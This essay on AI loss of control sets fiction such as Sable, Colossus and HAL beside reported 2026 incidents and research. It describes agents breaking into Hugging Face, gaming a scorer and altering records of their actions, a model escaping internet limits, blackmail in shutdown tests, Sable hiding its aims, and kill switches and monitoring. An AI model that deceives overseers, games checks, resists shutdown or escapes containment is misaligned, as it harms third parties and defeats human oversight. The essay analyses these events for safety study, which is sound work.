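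A company called Galvanic has trained an AI called Sable, which has a long-term memory and does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read. Before releasing it, the company runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. During the night Sable's reasoning turns from mathematics to its own situation. Training has left it with aims that Galvanic neither chose nor knows about, and it could pursue them better with more resources and without people who might change it. Sable hides this conclusion, so in the morning Galvanic finds some good mathematics and sees no reason to worry.

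Copies of Sable later run on computers outside Galvanic's control. They acquire money and recruit people, and Sable causes a deadly pandemic. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and to replace the workers who died. In time Sable becomes far more capable, and nobody survives.

Galvanic could have ended the overnight run at any moment by stopping a job on its own computers. Once copies are running elsewhere, switching off the original achieves little, and the staff don't know there is anything to switch off. Control is lost for good without the AI making a threat or refusing an order.

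Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this course in detail. They compare it to playing chess against a much stronger program. You can't predict its moves, or you would be as good as it is, but you can predict that it will win. The analogy works if the AI is that much stronger and the contest lasts long enough for the difference to matter. Sable isn't so far ahead at first, and its early plans depend on many secret steps, any of which somebody might notice. Whether those plans work therefore depends a good deal on how closely people are watching and what they do when they see something odd.

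| | *Colossus* | *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | An open threat soon after the switch-on, then a long and useless resistance | Spartacus adapts faster than the experimenters planned for | One night to turn against the company, then a long hidden advance |
| The AI's motive | To prevent war, as its builders intended | To survive, as the experimenters intended | Aims that came out of training and that nobody chose |
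| Who could have stopped it | The president, before handing over the missiles | The experimenters, by not starting, or the military, by destroying the station | Galvanic's staff, before copies got out |
| Whether the loss is permanent | Yes, though a 1974 sequel ends it with help from Mars | No, because Spartacus decides to stop fighting | Yes, because everyone dies |

A machine's speed matters less than one might expect. Forbin's technicians plan for three years and still fail, because they cannot force Colossus to do anything. Galvanic also has plenty of time but doesn't use it, because nobody there sees a problem. Speed is most dangerous when people can still switch the machine off but need time to decide whether to do so.

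In all three stories, somebody could have prevented the loss of control, but only while the evidence of danger was weak or absent. A laboratory that waits for proof before stopping a system may therefore wait too long, though it will get little done if it stops at every oddity.

### What people noticed at OpenAI, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached external computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being told to. They also got into some of OpenAI's own systems.

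The company had warnings well before that, as Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical report. Forlini gives most of the later dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet when they are not allowed to |
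| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal OpenAI tool raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
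| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The detail most like fiction is the message of 17 July, in which OpenAI wrote to the victim of the break-in as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the break-in.

By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. According to Reuters, the two companies first spoke on 20 July, which conflicts with OpenAI's date of 17 July unless Reuters meant the first conversation about who was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role only in the week of the announcement.

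Hugging Face also contained the intrusion, with help from its own AI, before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI had the agents on its own computers and could have stopped them by ending the test. Hugging Face could only defend itself, and didn't know whose agents they were. On 19 July, days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, agents were still getting into OpenAI's own systems.

The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent all this. The security tool worked, but the people who reviewed its findings judged that the test did not need to stop. That was more than three weeks before the company understood what its agents had been doing. The staff on call didn't know what would follow, and companies that test hacking skills see suspicious activity all the time because they are testing for it. But the sighting in May should have made the June alert more worrying. It is unclear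 from Axios' account whether the staff on call knew about that sighting.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't understand why leading laboratories failed to analyse the logs of what their agents do, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". Reuters' sources gave the explanation that OpenAI runs many tests at once and its staff find it hard to follow them all. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to examine the episode, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody could read that many messages as they were written, so monitoring on this scale has to be mostly automatic, and people have to trust it enough to act on it.

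OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, which is unusually open for an AI company. However, it asked them to study only the week from 7 to 13 July. The outside evidence about what the agents did is therefore good, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own report for the staff's decisions in May and June.

Other companies besides OpenAI were slow to notice what their agents had done. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached someone outside the companies. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip that went undetected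 for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. The columnist puts the true number of incidents at more than 80, based on a personal count that readers can't easily check, and Mitiga sells protection against such incidents. The reported delays, however, come from the companies' own disclosures.

### From two and a half hours to 35 seconds

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. In August it also set time limits for its staff. According to Help Net Security, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected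 to pause the work.

This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June by making uncertainty a reason to stop. Galvanic's staff would have needed a similar rule, but it would have helped them only if something had raised an alert.

The rule was tested soon afterwards, in September, when a model in training got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the failed automatic stop had caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped.

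This took an afternoon, compared with more than a week in July, but that was still well over the hour that the August rule allowed. The reviewer had a working alert, and the run could be stopped by hand. But people seem to have assumed that nothing serious was wrong because the automatic stop hadn't triggered, much as HAL's controllers let its perfect record count against the evidence in front of them. An automatic stop can make people slower to act if they assume that it would already have triggered in a real emergency.

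OpenAI responded with Control Room, which it announced on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job has an identification number, and whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from the job. The stop takes effect within 35 seconds.

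This design is the opposite of Colossus in two ways. The stop doesn't rely on the job to stop itself, because the check runs in the software that supplies the model's output. And if Control Room itself breaks down, it rejects every request, so an accident leaves the models idle, whereas Forbin built Colossus to keep running whatever happens to the people around it.

The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives. In July most of the delay came before anyone would have given an order, and in September part of it came from people being unsure whether to give one. A faster switch removes the last and probably the shortest of these delays. Control Room would have helped in September, when the automatic stop failed, but on 27 June it would have helped only if the staff on call had decided to use it.

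OpenAI treats isolation as one part of a larger system, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company writes that the July incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors models whenever its staff use them with tools. Before starting a research job that involves agents, a team needs an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe. The company says these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

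The protections also change as a model moves through the company. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff begin using the model for real work, it gets wider access, and the company relies more on its good behavior. This order is sensible, but it gives the model its widest access when safety depends more heavily on its aims, which nobody can yet check directly.

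OpenAI runs a test similar to Dyer's. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, so that people can find the weaknesses first. It improves on Hogan's test because it runs continuously and nobody has to give the models a fear of death. But OpenAI's models are only doing as they are asked, so they may not try as hard as Spartacus, which is fighting for its life. A failed attack is good evidence that the containment works only if the attacker was really trying. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6 Astra did worse at programming tasks when they described the work as safety research, though nothing published suggests that the company's models hold back when they attack the containment.

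### Whether the stories came true

Under the definitions of loss of control, the incidents of 2026 were partial and temporary failures. The July incident arguably meets the EU code's broad definition, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents and did not shut them down for more than a week, unaware that it had a reason to. It does not meet the narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and people were able to stop them. *Scientific American* noted that the damage the companies have disclosed was limited.

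Colossus's builders know exactly what it is doing but can't stop it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents but didn't know what they were doing. Galvanic ends up not knowing what its AI is doing and unable to stop it.

Many people nevertheless thought the films had come true. In a September 2026 NPR radio discussion, *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, host Scott Detrow said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for two years and couldn't believe that James Cameron's films now felt like serious warnings. Science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel preferred *Ex Machina*, because its ending makes viewers realise they never knew what Ava was thinking. He had read some of the agents' messages to one another, found them "zany", and called the episode "sci-fi coming to life".

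Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to this kind of language the day after OpenAI's announcement. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argues that words such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" confuse autonomy with a badly designed reward. The agents were following OpenAI's instruction to do as well as possible in a test of hacking skill, not plans of their own. OpenAI had also reduced their usual reluctance to attack computer systems and given them tools to do so.

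Later evidence supports much of this. Some of the tasks in the test may have been impossible, and the hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that a training run had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods. According to the TechRadar column, the models in Anthropic's cases had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding had left the test machines connected to the internet. The computer in *WarGames* similarly cannot tell a game from a real war.

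Other findings, which METR and Redwood published after Khlaaf wrote, are harder to fit into this account. According to METR and Redwood, the agents that broke into Hugging Face already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers, and they altered records of what they had done. Their goal was still a good score, but a system that hides its actions from whoever is checking them is harder to control, whatever its reasons.

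The argument about set tasks is also weaker than it seems, because the machines in the better stories are pursuing set tasks too. Colossus was built to prevent war. HAL had two orders it could not reconcile. Hogan's network was asked to remove a ridge, and that scene is probably the closest in these works to what happened in July. In both cases, people who had no part in planning the job had to be protected from it. Brumfiel acknowledged both views, pointing out that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but that they were given a task and went about it this way.

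The incident resembles Hogan's accident more than *The Terminator*, since nothing suggests that the agents wanted to harm anybody or take power. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was completely normal and that companies had run such tests for years. But the models had become strong enough for a failed test to do damage elsewhere, so Saxe expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point.

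The largest difference is in what people had let the machine control. In *Colossus*, a president gives the machine control of the missiles in a ceremony, and the engineers seal the door. The machine doesn't have to seize nuclear silos, which Detrow said AI was nowhere near doing. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. If both countries keep to that agreement, neither can hand its missiles to a machine as the president does at the start of *Colossus*.

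## Stories as evidence about AI and as an influence on it

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, NPR's host thought of *The Terminator* and its science correspondent thought of *Ex Machina*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the story of Sable, had already objected to this habit in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response mentions the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The fallacy is drawing conclusions about the real world from things a writer made up for a story. Yudkowsky first used the name in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

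The argument's premise is that writers choose events to suit their stories. James Cameron had Skynet launch the missiles because his film needed a war. He could have made the same choice whether the real chance of such a launch was one in two or one in a billion, so the launch in the film is not evidence for either figure.

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and films supply vivid examples. Viewers know that Skynet doesn't exist, but they remember it much as an engineer remembers a real accident. A proper forecast would give several outcomes with a probability for each, but that makes for a bad story. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. He thinks the worst effect of relying on a writer's imagination is that people stop imagining possibilities for themselves.

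The argument also applies to people who dismiss a danger because they have seen it in a film, since it implies that a film can't make an event more or less likely.

### Why detail persuades

Every detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it less probable, because one more thing has to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that some laboratory will lose control of a model in the next few years.

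| Scenario | Chance of the new detail | Chance of the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory loses control of a model | – | 30% |
| It happens in a single night | 1 in 3 | 10% |
| Copies of the model also escape over the internet | 1 in 2 | 5% |
| A government also covers it up | 1 in 5 | 1% |

The last row would make the best film, and many readers would also find it the most believable. In a 1982 study reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two powers then to break off relations. The second group, whose scenario included a reason for the break, gave an estimate roughly three times as high,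 even though that scenario can't happen without the first.

Critics of a scenario can make the opposite mistake. Proving that no government could cover up the escape rules out the last row but doesn't change the 30% in the first row. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they decline to defend the details of Sable's story. Their defence is fair, but the support for their conclusion then has to come from the arguments in the rest of their book.

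### What a story can establish

In his essay, Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that people may as well use a science fiction writer's work, since nobody claims that the films are true and the writer has at least tried to picture the future.

A single fictional example can refute a claim that something could never happen, however unlikely the example is. *2001* is a counterexample to the claim that a computer is safe as long as it follows orders, because HAL becomes dangerous when its orders conflict. Asimov wrote stories for decades that gave counterexamples to his own Laws of Robotics.

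The example has to be coherent, though, and a film can obscure a missing step by cutting to the next scene. In *Electric Dreams* (1984), a home computer comes to life after its owner pours champagne on it. The audience accepts this, but the film doesn't show that anything like it is possible.

Writing out each step can also expose an error that a general claim would hide, such as the Omegas' implausibly high income from Mechanical Turk. The dates and test scores in *AI 2027* let its writers grade their forecasts later. In both cases, the information comes from checking the story against outside facts.

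A story can also be evidence of what its writer believes. *Red Heart* shows how an alignment researcher thinks a secret project might go wrong. That opinion deserves about as much weight as it would in an interview, and fictional details such as the spies and the mountain laboratory don't add to that weight.

### What films leave out

In *Untold AI* (2018), Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about technology in science fiction, set out to find which stories about AI were missing from film and television. He began with a workshop where eight participants wrote down every example of on-screen AI they could think of. He then added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb, which brought the list to about 120 films, series and episodes.

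For each title, Noessel noted what an audience might reasonably conclude about real AI. He calls these conclusions "takeaways". He also read manifestos from groups concerned with the future of AI, condensed their demands into one list, and looked for demands that matched a takeaway.

| Where the idea appears | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| On screen and in the manifestos | 22 demands | AI should share human goals; people should be able to correct or unplug it without retaliation; no group should monopolise it |
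| Only in the manifestos | 27 demands | AI should explain its decisions and say how confident it is; people need ways to measure risk; the law should settle who is liable |
| Only on screen | 12 takeaways | AI suddenly becomes conscious; it is evil from the start; it wants to be human; it learns to value life |

Screenwriters and AI specialists shared many fears, but films mostly left out the work of preventing the disaster, such as research, measurement and law. Noessel thinks this is because building things is slow, repetitive and dull to watch. The shortage of stories about monitoring AI puzzled him more, since television already has plenty of police and courtroom dramas that could use the idea.

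He also ranked the titles. Each got a point for every takeaway that matched a demand and lost five for every myth. He then multiplied the total by the title's score from film critics, so a highly rated film can rank above a more accurate one. The television series *Person of Interest* came first, followed by *Alien*, *Colossus* and *2001*. *Ex Machina* was sixth and *The Terminator* eighth.

Noessel says that condensing the manifestos was interpretation, not science. Someone else might have merged different demands and got different totals. His count of missing demands rose to 29 after he added two more manifestos, one of which he had helped write. The manifestos also record what some specialists worried about, not what AI is like. Their writers had grown up with many of the same films, so some of the agreement may come from the films.

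### *WarGames* and computer security

Noessel wanted better stories because he believed science fiction affects how people vote and what they do at work. The best-known case of a film affecting policy is *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into a military computer and nearly starts a war.

On 8 June 1983, President Reagan met with cabinet members and members of Congress. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, he put down his notes, asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*, and described the plot at length when nobody had. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) recounts that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". A series of studies followed, and 15 months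 later Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* is dated 17 September 1984, which fits Kaplan's account. It opens by describing rapid advances in microelectronics and the new security problems they bring. The directive does not mention *WarGames*, but this proves little, since a president would hardly cite a film in such a document. However, the reasons it gives were good and would have existed without the film.

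*Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, describes how the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had also consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning since 1967 that a network is only as secure as its weakest part. Ware assured them that the danger they were dramatising was real. The film therefore passed on a specialist's warning to a president who might never have read it in a technical paper.

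The film may have moved Reagan, but he did not treat it as proof. He asked someone to find out, and Vessey's answer was the evidence. The film very probably affected when the government acted, but it is harder to say whether the government would have acted without it. That same summer, the FBI caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had got into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. Many retellings, including BRG's, rely on Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so they do not independently confirm the account, although MEL also interviewed people who had watched the film with Reagan.

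The resulting policy dealt with who could get into a computer, as the teenager had, which was the part of the plot that Ware had confirmed. It did not address the problem of an AI that can't tell a game from a war.

### President Biden's film night

Forty years later, another president, Joe Biden, watched a film about AI at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own submarine. Reed told the Associated Press in October 2023 that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. Biden had just signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

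This is much weaker evidence of influence than the account of Reagan. Reed was describing a president who was already worried, and according to the same news story, Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard how software could clone a voice. The White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May, two months before the film came out. The film may have added some urgency, but nobody has described it as leading to a question, a study or a clause in the order. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

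### The blackmail tests

A story can also influence an AI directly, because language models learn from text that includes novels, plot summaries and arguments about killer robots. Noessel did not consider this in 2018. He dismissed stories in which an AI learns to value life, partly because he assumed programmers would set its goals from the start.

Anthropic began to suspect that stories were influencing AI after a series of tests that resembled a thriller. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. In the best-known version, the model learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few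 other ways to reach their goals, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. They considered three possibilities:

- Anthropic's safety training was rewarding this sort of behaviour by accident;
- the behaviour was a side effect of training for other skills;
- the safety training did not cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its first round of training on text.

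They concluded that the third was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary conversations, and almost none showed a model using tools to act on its own. The rate of bad behaviour also kept falling during later training, even in a model that had received no special treatment, which would be surprising if the later training were the cause.

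On this account, Claude treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. In a related test of whether it would sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly fairly often under its own name, and worse when the prompt gave the AI a different name. The researchers took this difference as a sign that the model was stepping out of the character that safety training had given it.

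### Training on better stories

Kutasov and colleagues then used other models to write new training material. For the first experiment, this material was stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long description of how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was about blackmail. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of one), then gave it some ordinary conversation training. It misbehaved significantly less often in the tests than a model trained without the stories.

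The researchers later produced about 12,000 stories that also describe what the AI character is thinking. The character sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Many of the stories are just about an awkward exchange with a user. The researchers added them to a larger set of documents about the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts.

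| What they trained the model on | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI refusing similar temptations | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | Average of three tests | 22% | About 3% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, together with stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

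The last row uses a different test and starting point, so its 19% can't be compared directly with the other results. It also combines the effect of the stories with that of the other documents. Adding the stories to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test, which is a better estimate of the effect of the stories alone.

The advice examples were a more efficient remedy than the stories, at only 3 million tokens, even though in them the person has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Both the stories and the advice examples show a decision and the reasons for it. Including the reasons seems to matter, since the examples of refusal in the first two rows did much more good when they included an explanation.

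Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychologically healthy characters were necessary, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but the researchers say this does not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they have not tried.

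### The cure and the cause

The experiments show that new stories can change how a model behaves. This doesn't establish that old stories made it behave badly, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. They did not test this directly by removing the science fiction from Claude's training data and training the model again. Claude could also have learned to blackmail Kyle from thrillers and news reports, which are full of people who use a secret to save themselves. A model with a strong goal and one obvious means of reaching it might copy them even if it had never been trained on science fiction about AI. Claude's better behaviour under its own name is consistent with the science fiction theory, but it could also mean that the safety training had become associated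 with the name.

An earlier result fits the theory less well. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55% of runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it wrote that this was probably a test. If the model were simply playing a part in a story, we might expect more blackmail when it thought the situation was made up. But a model that suspects a test may also behave well because it thinks it is being graded, so the result isn't conclusive.

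### Removing AI from the training data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who work outside Anthropic, came closer to a direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned villains such as HAL, about 9% of the collection. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly for one model and well for the other.

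They then asked each model what an AI would do in thousands of difficult situations, giving it one good and one bad answer to choose from. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, based on Agent-4's plan for Agent-5, an AI has to decide whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The artificial documents covered only some of the questions, so they could use the rest to test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

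| What the model read about AI | Bad answers, questions covered by the documents | Bad answers, other questions | Bad answers after further training, covered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 31% is the best evidence so far that what people have already written about AI makes models behave worse. But random answers would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% was close to chance. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever answer came first. Some of the difference may therefore come from how well the models handled the format. The researchers also had only enough resources to train each version once.

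The effect of bad examples is clearer when they come late in training. In models trained on the documents about badly behaved AIs only near the end of the first round of training, the share of bad answers rose to 67% or 74%, well above guessing. Some of the effect remained after further training. Without special instructions, those models then gave bad answers about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model.

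Surprisingly, a model that saw bad examples throughout the first round of training did better after further training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has seen a lot of it, but they are not sure.

Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of science fiction, because the researchers removed fiction and non-fiction together. The non-fiction includes safety researchers' technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers, and these could have done more harm than the fiction.

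The team also tried fiction as a remedy, adding old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and a second set of stories about a virtuous character. Neither worked nearly as well as the short documents about AIs in dangerous situations. The researchers point out that most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and that their small models may not have been able to apply a lesson from a novel to a question about resisting shutdown.

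Anthropic's success with stories doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Its models were more capable, and its stories explained the AI's decisions and followed a constitution that the other documents also discussed. The two teams also used different tests. But their different results are a reason not to assume that any cheerful story about robots will improve a model.

### When a model resembles a story

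If models learn from fiction, a resemblance between a real model and a fictional one is harder to interpret. Claude may have blackmailed Kyle partly because so many people had written about HAL, the computer in *2001*. In that case the film would be one of the causes of the blackmail, and the resemblance would not show that its makers understood how a threatened computer would behave, though the blackmail would be just as harmful to Kyle.

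Stories about AI don't influence all model behavior equally. Flawed rewards in OpenAI's training, for example, partly explain the break-in at Hugging Face, and a model could learn from such rewards even if nobody had ever written a story about AI.

The experiments also give writers little reason to stop inventing dangerous machines. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples helped far more than removing everything about AI from the training data, and that it worked almost as well when the bad examples stayed in. Developers can add good examples near the end of the first round of training, without asking novelists to change anything.
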